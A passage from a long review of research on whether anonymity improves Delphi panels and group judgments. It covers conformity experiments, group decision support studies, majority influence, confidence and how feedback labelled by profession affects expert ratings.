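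Experimenters have also simplified the procedures. Rowe and Wright compare testing a stripped-down Delphi to racing a Pekinese to find out whether dogs are faster than cats. Sackman's complaint about leaderless groups raises the same objection to the face-to-face side of the comparison, since those groups may also have been poor examples of their method. When both methods are tested in weakened form, the results show little about how a well-run panel would compare with a well-run meeting.

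Armstrong (1999), introducing Rowe and Wright's review, noted that there were few validation studies and that their reports often left out the relevant conditions, which made it difficult to identify which parts of Delphi were related to accuracy. No later meta-analysis seems to have replaced the 1999 count. More recent reviews tend to examine how organisers run their panels instead. *Applying the Delphi Method* (2025), a scoping review of Delphi studies in health care, found that most planned two or three rounds and that many said too little about how they had selected panelists or defined expertise. Better reporting would help, but these details cannot show whether the panels were right.

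### Four methods on the same ten questions

In *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* (2007), Green, Armstrong and Graefe called traditional meetings "inefficient and ineffective" for forecasting. When Graefe and Armstrong later tested this, they asked specialists to predict the result. None of the eight who replied expected meetings to beat any of the structured methods.

Graefe and Armstrong recruited 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania and randomly assigned them to 44 groups, most with four to six members. Each group used one of four methods, with eleven groups per method: an ordinary meeting, a nominal group, a two-round Delphi panel or a prediction market. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose final value depends on the correct answer, and the last price serves as the group's estimate.

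Every group estimated the same ten percentages and received an earlier figure for each as a starting point. For example, participants were told that 4.1 percent of Americans were 65 or older in 1900 and had to estimate the share in 2000. Each session lasted an hour. Bonuses went to the most accurate groups or, in the markets, to the most successful traders.

The average errors, in percentage points, were:

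- Delphi: 5.62
- Nominal groups: 5.92
- Prediction markets: 7.07
- Meetings: 7.21

Delphi's error was about 22 percent smaller than that of the meetings, but with only 11 groups for each method, the differences among the four methods were not statistically significant overall. On individual questions, Delphi was significantly more accurate than the meetings twice and never significantly less accurate. Nominal groups were significantly more accurate than the meetings on one question and significantly less accurate on another. The markets were significantly less accurate than the meetings on three questions and significantly more accurate on none.

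Graefe and Armstrong also compared the methods with the plain average of the estimates members made before any interaction. All three structured methods had a lower average error than this baseline over the ten questions, but only Delphi's improvement was statistically significant. They called the gains modest and expected interaction to help more on problems where each person knows something different.

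These groups had no hierarchy, which Graefe and Armstrong thought had favoured the meetings. None of the students had a senior colleague to please or a professional reputation to protect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about deference to status. A panel of eminent scientists and their former students might benefit much more from anonymity.

Participants' answers to questionnaires afterwards provide some indirect evidence of group pressure. People in the meetings had the least confidence in their group's answers and felt less free to participate than people in Delphi panels. Graefe and Armstrong suggest that group pressure may have kept people in the meetings from saying all they knew. But members of nominal groups, who also discussed their estimates face to face, felt freer to participate than Delphi panelists did, so anonymity was evidently not necessary for people to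 feel free to contribute.

### What changes besides anonymity

Graefe and Armstrong describe their procedures in enough detail to show how much separates the four methods:

| Feature | Meeting | Nominal group | Delphi | Prediction market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimate before any contact | No | Yes | Yes | In 6 of 11 groups |
| Names attached to estimates | Yes | In the discussion, but not at the end | No | No |
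| Exchange of reasons | Spoken | Spoken | Written comments, if panelists chose to make them | None |
| Turn-taking | Open conversation | Open conversation | Everyone answers in each round | Anyone may trade at any time |
| Numerical feedback | Whatever members mention | Whatever members mention | Every estimate, with the mean, median and spread | The current price |
| Estimates per person | No private estimate counts | Two | Two | Continuous trading |
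| Group answer | Agreed by the members | Median of final estimates | Median of final estimates | Last price |

The meeting and the Delphi panel differ in all seven rows, and the gap of 1.59 points between their average errors is the combined effect of those differences, some of which may have offset others. Anonymity may account for all or none of the gap. It could even have increased the error, for example by 1 point while the other changes reduced it by 2.59.

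Averaging is a rival explanation. A meeting that must agree on one number can settle on the view of its most persistent member, whereas a median weights every answer equally. In the model of a panel of ten, estimates became much less precise when everyone moved halfway towards a single leader. An organiser could reduce the leader's influence by collecting signed estimates after the discussion and averaging them. People might still defer to the leader, but the estimates of those who disagreed would count towards the result.

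Graefe and Armstrong's design can be used to check how much averaging matters, because everyone in the meetings also wrote down a personal estimate after the discussion. If the median of those estimates were more accurate than the group's agreed answer, the improvement would come from having members answer separately and then combining their answers, since the discussion would be the same in both cases.

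The nominal groups' average error was 1.29 points lower than that of the meetings, about four fifths of Delphi's advantage, even though members could see and hear who was arguing for what. Taken at face value, this suggests that argument anonymity contributed little and that most of the gain came from features that Delphi and nominal groups share, such as a private first estimate, a chance to revise it and a median at the end. But both methods also keep final answers private, so response anonymity could still have contributed.

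Anonymity alone may not be enough to improve accuracy. Traders in the prediction markets were anonymous to one another, yet their average error was almost as large as that of the face-to-face meetings. Graefe and Armstrong thought this might be because traders could not explain why they were buying or selling. The four methods did not differ significantly overall, so all of these comparisons are weak evidence.

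The earlier experiments also varied more than anonymity. In RAND's test with ten students, the questionnaire groups had four rounds, statistical feedback and a median answer, while the discussion groups had a randomly chosen leader and gave a joint answer. In Campbell's experiment, the Delphi panels differed from the other groups in privacy, feedback and the way members interacted. Adding more such comparisons to Rowe and Wright's tally would help establish whether Delphi as a whole works, but not how much anonymity contributes.

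Testing anonymity alone takes only two procedures, whereas testing every combination of seven features would take 128, even with only two versions of each feature. Two sets of panels would answer the same questions over the same number of rounds, receive the same kind of feedback and have their final estimates averaged in the same way, but only one set would see names beside the estimates.

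## What changes when only anonymity is varied?

No published experiment on Delphi, the nominal group technique or IDEA seems to have shown names to some panels and hidden them from others while keeping everything else the same. An obscure one may exist, but in the well-known experiments, researchers either changed several features at once or kept all their Delphi panelists anonymous. Rowe and Wright treat anonymity as a defining feature of Delphi, so a researcher who put names on the estimates would arguably no longer be testing Delphi.

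The nearest evidence comes from two other lines of research. Social psychologists have exposed people to a majority that gives wrong answers and varied whether the majority can learn each person's answer. Researchers who study computer-supported meetings have asked groups to type comments with or without names attached. Both come closer to isolating anonymity than comparing Delphi with an ordinary meeting does. However, most of these researchers measured how much people conformed or contributed, and far fewer checked whether the answers got better.

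### Public and private answers

Deutsch and Gerard had students judge, either anonymously or face to face, which of three lines was as long as a standard line. On 12 of every 18 trials, the three other participants all gave the same wrong answer. Each student did one series of 18 trials with the lines in view and another from memory, so they could copy at most 24 errors.

In the face-to-face version, the other three were confederates of the experimenters who announced their answers aloud. In the anonymous version, students behind partitions watched lights that supposedly showed what the others had chosen. Some students in each version first wrote down their own answer. With 11 to 13 students in each condition, the average numbers of copied errors were:

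| What students wrote down first | Face to face | Anonymous | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 | 16% |
| Their answer, on an unsigned sheet that nobody collected | 1.67 | 1.37 | 18% |
| Their answer, on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 | 45% |

In all three comparisons, students copied fewer errors when they were anonymous, but writing an answer down first reduced copying much more. Students who had written on the unsigned sheet copied far fewer errors in front of the majority than anonymous students who had written nothing. If the same were true of expert panels, a private first estimate would protect panelists from a mistaken majority better than anonymity does. Delphi and IDEA provide both, so someone comparing either method with an ordinary meeting could easily attribute the effect of the first estimate to anonymity.

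Anonymity also seemed to matter more when the judgment was harder. Among students who had written nothing down, it reduced copied errors by 0.23 when they could see the lines and by 0.93 when they judged from memory. People who are unsure of their answer may be more afraid to be alone in giving it, which would explain this pattern. But Deutsch and Gerard note that the difference between the two series was not statistically significant.

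The overall effect of anonymity was reported as significant at the 0.001 level, which is hard to reconcile with groups of 13. If every student had the same chance of copying the majority on each trial, and the trials were independent, the number of copied errors would vary between students with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A gap of 1.16 or more in favour of anonymity, the size found among students who had written nothing, would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. Real students also differ in how readily they conform, which makes chance gaps larger. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

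The two versions also differed in medium, because students behind partitions could not see or hear the majority. Deutsch and Gerard acknowledged that, for students who did not realise they were anonymous, the partitions merely removed the immediate pressure of raised eyebrows and looks of amazement. They thought complete anonymity would have had a stronger effect, but it is equally possible that some of the effect they found came from the partitions rather than anonymity.

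A better comparison would keep people in the same setting and change only whether the others learn their answers. *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) combined 125 line-judging experiments. In 40 of them, participants sat in separate booths and received false reports of the others' answers. Some participants believed the rest of the group would learn their answers, and some believed it would not. Bond measured conformity as the increase in errors, in standard deviations, when people faced a majority. He adjusted the figures for other differences between the experiments, such as their date and the proportion of women.

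With a majority of three, the average effect in the booths was 0.99 both in the 17 experiments with public answers and in the five with private answers. When people sat face to face, it was 0.86 in 25 experiments with public answers and 1.47 in the only two with private answers. Bond concluded that people conformed roughly as much in private as in public.

In the booths, larger majorities seemed to matter more when answers were private. Each additional majority member raised conformity by 0.088 standard deviations in private and 0.034 in public. Private answers should respond to the size of the majority if people treat each additional answer as further evidence. But in the face-to-face experiments, private conformity fell as the majority grew. Bond suggests that participants may have become suspicious of so many people being wrong together, or may have reacted against the pressure once they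 could do so in private. He had only four such experiments, so this result could easily disappear with more data.

Private answers may still make a difference despite these figures. Only 15 of the 125 experiments had private answers, and Bond was comparing groups that different researchers had recruited, often years apart. He warns that small features of the procedure, which published reports may not mention, can affect conformity.

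Experiments that vary privacy directly avoid this problem, and Bond describes one by Insko and colleagues from 1985. They asked 203 female undergraduates to judge colours, in public or in private, after hearing from either one other person or four. Hearing from four people rather than one increased conformity more when answers were public. Bond also cites this experiment as support for the common view that people conform more in public, face-to-face settings, though his own comparison did not support that view. Most likely, private answers reduce conformity somewhat in some settings, but the effect varies too much to show up reliably across experiments.

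The age of the experiments may also matter. The median date of those Bond combined is 1966. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, reviewed 133 studies of the same kind from 17 countries and found that conformity in American studies had declined since the 1950s. If people now feel less pressure to agree with strangers about the length of a line, anonymity may affect their answers less than it did in the older experiments.

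In the line-judging experiments, the majority was wrong by design, so less conformity automatically meant more accuracy. When the majority is sometimes right, less conformity can raise or lower accuracy.

Suppose a panelist disagrees with the majority on a series of questions that each have several possible answers. She is right on a fraction *a* of them, the majority is right on a fraction *b*, and on the rest both are wrong. If anonymity makes her adopt the majority's answer on a fraction *c* fewer of the questions, regardless of who is right, her accuracy changes by

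c(a − b).

In the line-judging task, a panelist answering alone is almost always right (*a* is close to 1) and the majority is always wrong (*b* is 0), so accuracy rises by about as much as conformity falls (*c*). For the students who had written nothing down, *c* was 1.16 out of 24, or about 5 percentage points. On a harder set of questions, where the panelist is right 30 percent of the time and the majority 60 percent, the same reduction in conformity would make her about 1.5 percentage points less accurate. Evidence that anonymity reduces conformity therefore does not show whether it improves a panel's estimates.

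### Names on a shared screen

Research on group decision support systems (GDSS) comes closer to measuring the quality of a group's work. People using a GDSS usually sit in one room at separate computers and type ideas and comments, some of which appear on a shared screen. Designers often made the comments anonymous, hoping to free people from the pressures of a meeting.

Many researchers compared group decision support systems (GDSS) with unsupported meetings. In 1992 McLeod combined 13 such studies and found that groups using the systems tended to make better decisions and stay more focused on the task. They also took longer, reached less consensus and were less satisfied. These differences can't be attributed to anonymity alone, because people using a GDSS also type instead of speaking, can all contribute at once, and follow a structure imposed by the software. Some of these groups may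 not even have been more anonymous, because their members faced each other across the room and sometimes talked.

The best-known experiments on status don't isolate the effect of anonymity. In 1991 Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna asked groups with one high-status and three low-status members to make decisions both face to face and by email. In person, the high-status member dominated the discussion and was more often the first to argue for a particular decision. By email, participation was more equal, and low-status members were about as likely to argue for a decision first. Psychologists call this the equalization effect. In 1995, however, Weisband, Schneider and Connolly reported that status differences persisted when groups communicated by computer. Email also lets everyone finish without being interrupted, so more equal participation by email doesn't show what would happen if a panel kept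 the same medium and removed only the names.

Experiments on the communication medium are much more common than experiments on anonymity. Fjermestad (2004), in *An analysis of communication mode in group support systems research*, analysed 145 experiments that varied how groups communicated. Postmes and Lea (2000), in *Social processes and group decision making*, looked for experiments that varied anonymity among people who were all using a group decision support system (GDSS), and found 12.

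Those 12 experiments involved 1,432 participants in 332 groups. In most, the software labelled comments with their writers' names in some groups but not in others. Postmes and Lea expressed the effects as correlations between anonymity and each outcome. A positive correlation means anonymous groups scored higher. By convention, a correlation of 0.1 is small and one of 0.5 is large.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
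|---|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | 8 | −0.02 | −0.14 to 0.12 |
| Number of original solutions | 10 | 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.20 |
| Satisfaction | 7 | −0.01 | −0.26 to 0.13 |
| Perceived effectiveness of the system | 3 | −0.28 | −0.81 to 0.26 |
| Total number of comments | 9 | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.37 |
| Number of critical remarks | 6 | 0.51 | 0.13 to 0.82 |

Anonymous groups wrote slightly more and criticised much more, but their decisions were no better. Postmes and Lea also report that anonymous participants rated the system as significantly less effective. That finding is shaky because it rests on three experiments and its confidence interval includes zero.

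The result for decision quality is the most direct evidence available on whether anonymity improves a group's output. It rules out a large average benefit in these conditions. The top of the confidence interval, a correlation of 0.12, would mean that anonymous groups made better decisions by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That benefit could still be worthwhile. An experiment would need roughly 250 groups in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, whereas Graefe and Armstrong had 11 for each method.

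Postmes and Lea infer from the result that anonymity probably does not explain why GDSS groups decided better than unsupported ones. They think the benefit may come from letting everyone contribute at once or from the structure the software imposes. This fits Graefe and Armstrong's finding that nominal groups, whose members argue openly, had most of Delphi's advantage over ordinary meetings.

The result may not apply to a panel of senior experts, though. The groups were temporary and generally met for no more than 30 or 40 minutes. Their members, like Graefe and Armstrong's students, probably had little reason to defer to one another, so these experiments could easily have missed an effect on deference to eminent colleagues. The experiments also dealt mainly with argument anonymity, because the software hid who wrote each comment rather than who gave each estimate.

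### More criticism

Anonymity had its strongest effect on criticism. In one of the 12 experiments, reported in *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task* (Jessup, Connolly and Galegher, 1990), anonymous group members made more comments than named ones. Their comments were more critical and probing, and more often built on other people's ideas. A panel organiser might well want this criticism, since it can expose a faulty argument before it influences the estimates. But across the experiments that Postmes and Lea combined, the extra criticism did not come with better decisions.

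The effect of anonymity on criticism also depended on whether people could see each other. In an experiment by Jessup and Tansik, anonymous participants were more critical than named ones when they sat close together, but less critical when they were dispersed and out of sight. Postmes and Lea found a similar pattern across studies. The average correlation between anonymity and criticism was 0.68 in the four comparisons where named participants could identify each other by sight, and 0.19 in the three where they could not. Postmes and Lea reverse the two sets at one point in their text, but their table and conclusion both link the stronger effect to people who could see each other. Most Delphi panelists work remotely, so anonymity may not make them more critical.

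Greater frankness does not explain the criticism well, because people who are out of sight as well as unnamed should feel the most free to criticise, and they did not criticise more. Postmes and Lea suggest that participants may have found it irritating to send anonymous messages to people sitting a few feet away, and may have been complaining about the system itself. In the three experiments that measured both criticism and opinions of the system, groups that made more critical remarks also thought the system less effective, with a correlation of −0.97. Three experiments are far too few to settle the matter, and none of the researchers recorded what the remarks were about.

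One of the 12 experiments is particularly relevant to IDEA, which labels estimates with codenames. Cooper and colleagues showed some groups the number of the computer that each comment came from and showed other groups no label, rather than comparing names with anonymity. The groups without labels produced more ideas. Postmes and Lea describe this effect as close to an outlier, but it was the strongest evidence in favour of anonymity on number of ideas. They infer that knowing a writer's name may matter less than being able to tell one writer from another.

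If they are right, codenames provide less protection than unlabelled answers, because a panelist whose codename appears beside a series of comments can still acquire a reputation under it. But Cooper and colleagues counted ideas, so their experiment doesn't show whether estimates are less accurate with codenames than with unlabelled answers.

Another limitation is that the meetings were short, whereas a Delphi panel may last for weeks. In *The Effects of Asynchronous Computer-Mediated Group Interaction on Group Processes*, Taylor and MacDonald studied two-week email discussions among people in different places. They varied how identifiable the participants were and how strongly they identified with their group. Uninhibited behaviour was more common in the identifiable groups, contrary to the usual assumption that people behave worse when nobody knows who they are. This offers some reassurance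 to organisers who worry that anonymity will make a long written discussion unruly. Taylor and MacDonald also used social identity theory to predict how much more extreme the groups' opinions would become and how cohesive the groups would be, but neither prediction was correct.

### Agreement and group norms

If anonymity weakens the pressure to conform, anonymous groups should find it harder to agree. Postmes and Lea found only two experiments that had measured consensus, too few to combine. McLeod (2000) tested the idea in *Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making* by asking anonymous and identified groups to reach a joint decision by computer. She found no significant difference in how many groups reached consensus.

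The anonymous groups reached that result differently. They wrote more persuasive messages and put more effort into managing the discussion, which McLeod attributes to the loss of other tools of persuasion and the difficulty of coordinating people without names. Members also found ways to label each other. Participants may therefore invent substitutes for hidden identities because they want to follow who is arguing for what. A Delphi facilitator prevents this by condensing the arguments into a digest, but it may be unavoidable in a free written discussion.

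Most of these experimenters treated anonymity as either present or absent. *Effects of source and participant anonymity and difference in initial opinions* (1998) reports a laboratory experiment that distinguished two forms. The terms suggest that source anonymity hides who wrote a contribution, and participant anonymity hides who is taking part. These correspond roughly to argument anonymity and membership anonymity on a panel.

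In the experiment, the effects of anonymity on participation, satisfaction and agreement after the discussion depended on its form and degree, and on whether members had started with similar or different opinions. An average over many groups could therefore hide effects that cancel out, and the result for a panel that already agrees may be a poor guide to one with two opposing camps. Part of the effect on participation seemed to arise because participants paid less attention to each other and more to the task. The experiment did not support the usual explanation that anonymity changes participation by making people less inhibited.

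Anonymity can also increase conformity, as the social identity model of deindividuation effects predicts. In *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Postmes, Spears and colleagues (2001) prompted some groups to think about efficiency and others about helping people, then had each group solve a task together by computer. Anonymous groups proposed solutions that matched the norm they had been prompted with, but identifiable groups did not. Neither kind of solution was correct or incorrect, so the result does not show that anonymity makes groups less accurate.

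Postmes and Lea describe an unplanned example from Jessup and George's study of anonymous groups. One member of a three-person group began posting silly comments, and a second soon joined in. The third pleaded with them to return to the task, then gave up and joined in too. Anonymity had not protected the dissenter from the other two members' influence. An expert panel is unlikely to go wrong in exactly this way, but a shared habit, such as treating high estimates as alarmist, could spread similarly.

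Researchers have recently tried a similar intervention on language models, though the results are not evidence about people. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had several copies of a language model answer a question, see another copy's answer, and then answer again. The prompts normally labelled one earlier answer as the model's own and the other as a peer's, and the researchers removed those labels. They tested five models, all fairly small by current standards, on four sets of questions. When the two earlier answers differed, the models adopted the peer's answer 54 percent of the time with labels and 44 percent without them, averaged over the 20 combinations of model and question set. This is a relative reduction of slightly less than a fifth. The reduction exceeded a third in two combinations, but in three others the models adopted the peer's answer more often without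 labels. On medical questions, one model abandoned correct answers for a peer's wrong ones 64.3 percent less often without labels, but it also corrected its own mistakes 14.9 percent less often. Nobody seems to have measured both effects in an anonymous panel of experts. The labels carried no information about status, so the experiment has no equivalent of a junior panelist who sees a famous colleague's estimate.

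### How many experiments measured accuracy?

The table lists the evidence about people. In it, an experiment counts as measuring accuracy only if following the majority could have led to a better answer as well as a worse one, which excludes the line-judging experiments. Only the eight GDSS experiments that measured decision quality might qualify. Even these are an imperfect match, because Postmes and Lea combined several kinds of task, and the quality of a group's decision differs from the distance between a median estimate and the truth.

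| Evidence | What varied | Main outcomes | Experiments that measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, nominal group and IDEA panels | No known experiment varied names alone | None | 0 |
| Deutsch and Gerard | Anonymity, together with the medium | Errors copied from a wrong majority | 0 of 1 |
| Bond | Public or private answers, mostly in separate experiments | Conformity to a wrong majority | 0 of 125 |
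| Postmes and Lea | Mainly names on typed comments | Ideas, comments, criticism, satisfaction, decision quality | 8 of 12, if decision quality counts |
| Taylor and MacDonald | Identifiability and strength of group identity | Uninhibited behaviour, extremity of opinions, cohesion | None among the main results |
| McLeod | Anonymous or identified discussion by computer | Consensus, persuasion, management of the discussion | None among the main results |
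| *Effects of source and participant anonymity and difference in initial opinions* | Two forms of anonymity, and similarity of opinions | Participation, satisfaction, agreement | None among the main results |
| Postmes and colleagues | Anonymity and the norm that experimenters prompted | Match between solutions and the norm | None among the main results |

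## Do anonymous panelists still follow the majority?

Anonymous panelists can still see how many people disagree with them. Bolger and Wright argue that Delphi leaves in place both normative and informational pressures towards consensus. They warn that consensus can make the final answer less accurate when a minority has good grounds for its view.

### How strongly does the majority pull?

Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, studied people forecasting Australian rules football, where forecasts can be checked against results. The majority's opinion had the strongest influence on whether forecasters changed their minds, regardless of whether the majority was right. Seeing other people's rationales added little.

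Following the majority usually leads to the right forecast if most forecasters are right about most matches. Rationales ought to help forecasters recognise when the majority is wrong, but in this study they apparently did not.

Experts seem to respond differently to large and small majorities. Barrios Cerrejón, Guilera Ferré and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus in the Delphi method*, analysed five Delphi studies in which 628 mental health experts answered all three rounds. The experts judged from their own experience whether each category was relevant. In the third round, they saw what percentage of the panel had called each category relevant in the second.

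When that figure was 75 percent or more, agreement grew further. When it was lower, opinions tended to move away from the group's view and agreement fell. The experts' professional and social backgrounds did not significantly explain who changed their opinions.

Chance would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a category with unusually high agreement in one round would usually have lower agreement in the next. But experts who simply thought again might also have confirmed the obvious categories and dropped the doubtful ones. The researchers would have needed a panel that answered the third round without feedback to rule this out. The categories also had no right answers, so the study cannot show whether the larger majorities deserved to be followed.

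In a 2023 experiment by Bolger and colleagues, people rarely changed their answers to match a two-thirds majority. The researchers asked 252 people, recruited online, ten yes-or-no questions about events in the near future. After answering each question, participants read between 6 and 18 other people's answers, each with a rationale, and could then revise their own. The researchers had collected these answers earlier from 30 people and selected them so that two thirds always disagreed with the participant. Participants changed at most just over one answer in ten.

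If the participant's own answer is included, the majority made up 57 percent of the smallest panels and 63 percent of the largest. Both figures are well below the 75 percent at which the mental health experts began to move towards the group. Anonymous panelists may therefore follow a large majority but not a narrow one. This is only a guess, since the two studies used very different tasks.

Participants changed fewer answers in simulated panels of 10 than in panels of 7, then changed more again as the panels grew to 19. If they had been responding only to the number of panelists who disagreed with them, they should have changed more answers with each increase in panel size.

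The experiment may also understate how far numerical estimates would move. Someone answering yes or no can only keep their answer or reverse it, whereas a panelist who has said 30 percent can compromise on 25.

Written comments can be persuasive even when readers know nothing about the writers. In *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media*, Szymanski, Cross and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Americans to choose one of four descriptions for each of ten inkblots. In a second phase, 242 of them looked at the same inkblots again. Some just repeated the task, and some saw the comment they had written the first time. Others read five anonymous comments, all favouring either the most popular description or the second most popular. The researchers' main prediction, registered in advance, was that people would move towards whichever description the comments favoured.

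Anonymous panelists still followed the majority. Compared with repeating the task, reading the comments multiplied the odds of choosing the most popular description by 2.37 (95 percent interval 1.55 to 3.63) and the second most popular by 4.34 (2.76 to 6.87). If a quarter of people would otherwise have chosen a description, the first factor would raise its share to 44 percent and the second to 59 percent.

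The participants were not told which description was the most popular. When they read comments supporting the second most popular one, it moved into first place for seven of the ten inkblots. They were evidently influenced by the opinions they happened to read rather than by what most people thought. Five comments on the same side may well have looked like a majority. A Delphi facilitator who summarizes a panel's rationales could influence panelists in a similar way by giving one side more space.

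Nobody in the experiment saw named comments, so it cannot show whether names would have made the comments more persuasive. An inkblot also has no correct description, and people may give up an opinion about one more easily than a professional judgment.

### Do reasons work better than averages?

In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, Rowe and Wright (1996) argued that researchers should study what makes people change their judgments instead of comparing whole techniques. In their experiment, panelists who saw reasons without averages improved more than those who saw averages or received no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth.

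In their later chapter, Rowe and Wright suggest that this reflects a difference between normative influence, which changes more opinions, and informational influence, which changes them for the better.

This interpretation does not explain why the panelists who received no feedback also changed their forecasts more than those who read reasons, since they had no group opinion to conform to. At least some of the extra change must therefore have come from people second-guessing themselves. The panelists who read reasons may have second-guessed themselves less, either because of the reasons they read or because writing out their own reasons committed them to their first answer, much as writing an answer down did for Deutsch and Gerard's students.

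The experiment is harder to reconcile with the football study, in which rationales made little difference. A visible majority may distract people from the arguments. In the 1996 experiment, panelists who read reasons had to judge them without seeing the panel's average forecasts. Football forecasters who knew what the majority thought could follow it instead of weighing the arguments.

However, Rowe and Wright cite a 1974 study by Best in which panelists who received both averages and reasons made more accurate judgments than those who received only averages. So seeing averages does not always stop people from learning from other panelists' reasons.

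A more likely explanation is that readers learn more from some rationales than from others. Football fans have probably seen the same results and injury reports, so they may learn little from another fan's rationale. The rationales in the 2023 experiment may have been similarly uninformative, because they came from 30 people recruited online who each had to write three for every question.

In that experiment, some participants read versions of a single rationale for each side, while others read three different ones. Reading different rationales made people no more likely to change their answers overall, and no more accurate. If none of the rationales contained much information, reading three of them would not have helped.

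If this explanation is right, sharing reasons should help panels whose members know different things. Bolger and Wright recommend drawing out detailed reasoning from panelists and making sure the others evaluate it properly. A one-line justification beside each number probably doesn't achieve this.

### Confident and wrong

Repeated rounds can make people surer of their answers without making those answers better. In *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions*, Boje and Murnighan asked 324 undergraduates to make estimates for four problems, three times each. They worked in groups of 3, 7 or 11 and received feedback either in conversation or in writing. The average estimates of randomly selected individuals were somewhat more accurate than those of groups with either kind of feedback, yet everyone became more confident over the three trials.

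Boje and Murnighan suspected that confidence grew because of groupthink, in which members value agreement over accuracy. If confidence also rose among people who simply answered again, as "everyone" implies, repetition could be part of the cause. The experiment is weak evidence on group size because it had no more than seven groups in each condition, as Bolger and colleagues point out. Still, there was no sign that replacing conversation with written feedback prevented the growth in confidence.

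A laboratory experiment at the University of Auckland shows how anonymous feedback can spread a confidently held mistake. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) asked 52 students five questions and let them answer each one ten times. Between rounds, students saw how many of the people linked to them had chosen each answer, but not who had chosen it or why.

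Each question had a right answer, a wrong answer and the option "I am not sure", worth 10, 0 and 6 tokens respectively. Choosing an answer had a higher expected reward than "I am not sure" only if a student was more than 60 percent sure of it, so students who gave a wrong answer in the first round were usually either fairly confident in it or willing to gamble.

The students' first answers strongly predicted how they finished:

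| First answer | Share answering correctly in later rounds |
|---|---|
| Correct | About 90% throughout |
| Not sure | About 50% by the last round |
| Wrong | About 25% by the last round |

On average, students who admitted they were unsure learned about twice as much as students who began with a wrong answer. The researchers thought the improvement was unlikely to come just from having more time to think, because they could compare against students who had received no information from others.

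Results differed greatly between questions, which the average does not show. Girard and colleagues distinguished difficult questions from "tricky" ones, which they measured by the share of students who got them wrong at the first attempt. One question came from a well-known reasoning test: if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? The answer is five minutes, but many people immediately think of 100.

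The group's eventual accuracy depended heavily on how tricky the question was. A few people who know the right answer can spread it through the feedback if the others recognize that they don't know, but if most people are confidently wrong, the feedback spreads their mistake.

The lack of reasons probably made this worse. Someone who has solved a logic problem can usually convince a group by explaining the solution, but a student in this experiment could only add one vote to a percentage. Five questions are too few to establish how often this happens, and the results would have looked very different with another five.

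Experiments in which people estimate numerical facts have also produced conflicting results. Girard and colleagues cite work by Lorenz and others in which learning about other people's answers made estimates less varied and raised confidence, but lowered accuracy. Critics disputed that interpretation, and a similar study with different statistical tests found that more feedback improved group decisions.

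### How status returns without names

If a facilitator publishes each panelist's confidence, the others can treat it as a substitute for reputation, even though someone who is "95 percent sure" may only have fallen for a tricky question. Confidence reported in a late round could be especially misleading if it has grown without any gain in accuracy, as it did in Boje and Murnighan's experiment.

Confident panelists can also gain influence by refusing to change their estimates, even if the facilitator never publishes their confidence. Suppose nine of ten panelists move halfway towards the panel's mean and the tenth stays put. The mean then moves 5 percent of the way towards the tenth panelist's estimate. After three such revisions, it has moved 14 percent of the way. This effect is small over the two or three rounds of a typical Delphi, but it accumulates, and stubborn panelists gain this influence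 whether or not they know more than the others.

The evidence that confident people resist the majority is mixed. In the inkblot experiment, participants who had been more confident in a different description were less likely to adopt the one the comments favoured. In the 2023 forecasting experiment, initial confidence had no significant effect on whether people changed their answers, but people who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness changed theirs more often.

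Feedback labelled by professional group can also bring back the influence of status. A nurse who sees that "surgeons" rated an item highly can defer to them without knowing who they are. The social identity model also predicts that such labels can strengthen panelists' loyalty to their own profession, which may lead them to resist the other profession's view instead.

The best evidence comes from Delphi surveys used to decide which outcomes or information matter most for a particular operation. Patients and health professionals rate each item from 1 (not essential) to 9 (absolutely essential). *Core outcome set development* (Macefield, Blencowe and colleagues, 2013) describes a survey on surgery for oesophageal cancer in which 185 patients and 126 professionals rated 67 items. The researchers then randomly assigned people in both groups to see either their own group's ratings or the ratings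 of both groups.

Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) report three trials of this kind in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*. According to a conference summary, *Three nested RCTs of dual or single stakeholder feedback within Delphi surveys* (2015), the type of feedback affected neither the proportion of items on which people changed their ratings nor the size of the changes.

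The result doesn't rule out deference to professionals, although strong deference might have led patients who saw the professionals' ratings to change their own more. Patients who saw only other patients' ratings may have moved towards those, while patients who saw both sets may have moved just as far towards the professionals' ratings. The average size of the changes would then be the same in both groups, even though the direction differed.

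An earlier trial suggests that the direction in which panelists revise their ratings depends on whose ratings they see. In 1999, Stephen Campbell and colleagues asked British family doctors and health managers to rate possible measures of the quality of care. They randomly assigned participants to see ratings from their own profession or from both professions combined. The other profession influenced the second-round ratings of participants who saw the combined feedback.

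All of these trials varied whose ratings participants saw, so they cannot isolate the effect of labeling ratings by profession. To do that, researchers would have to give everyone the same two sets of ratings and tell only half of the participants which profession each set came from.

Pooling the ratings removes the labels, but *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing these lists of outcomes, warns that pooled feedback hides disagreements between groups and makes the result depend on how many people each group contributes. Patients also seem more likely than professionals to call an outcome essential.

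For example, suppose 85 percent of the patients and 50 percent of the professionals in the oesophageal survey had rated an item 7 or higher. Pooled feedback would have shown 71 percent, just above the survey's 70 percent cut-off for an important item. With 126 patients and 185 professionals instead, the same percentages within each group would have produced a pooled figure of 64 percent. Panelists who followed the majority would therefore have been responding partly to how many patients and professionals were recruited.

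### Is Delphi consensus suggestion or learning?

Sackman thought Delphi produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He asked whether facilitators reward conformity or dissent. In his view, panelists converge because the procedure shows them how the others answered and invites them to reconsider, not because they have learned anything.

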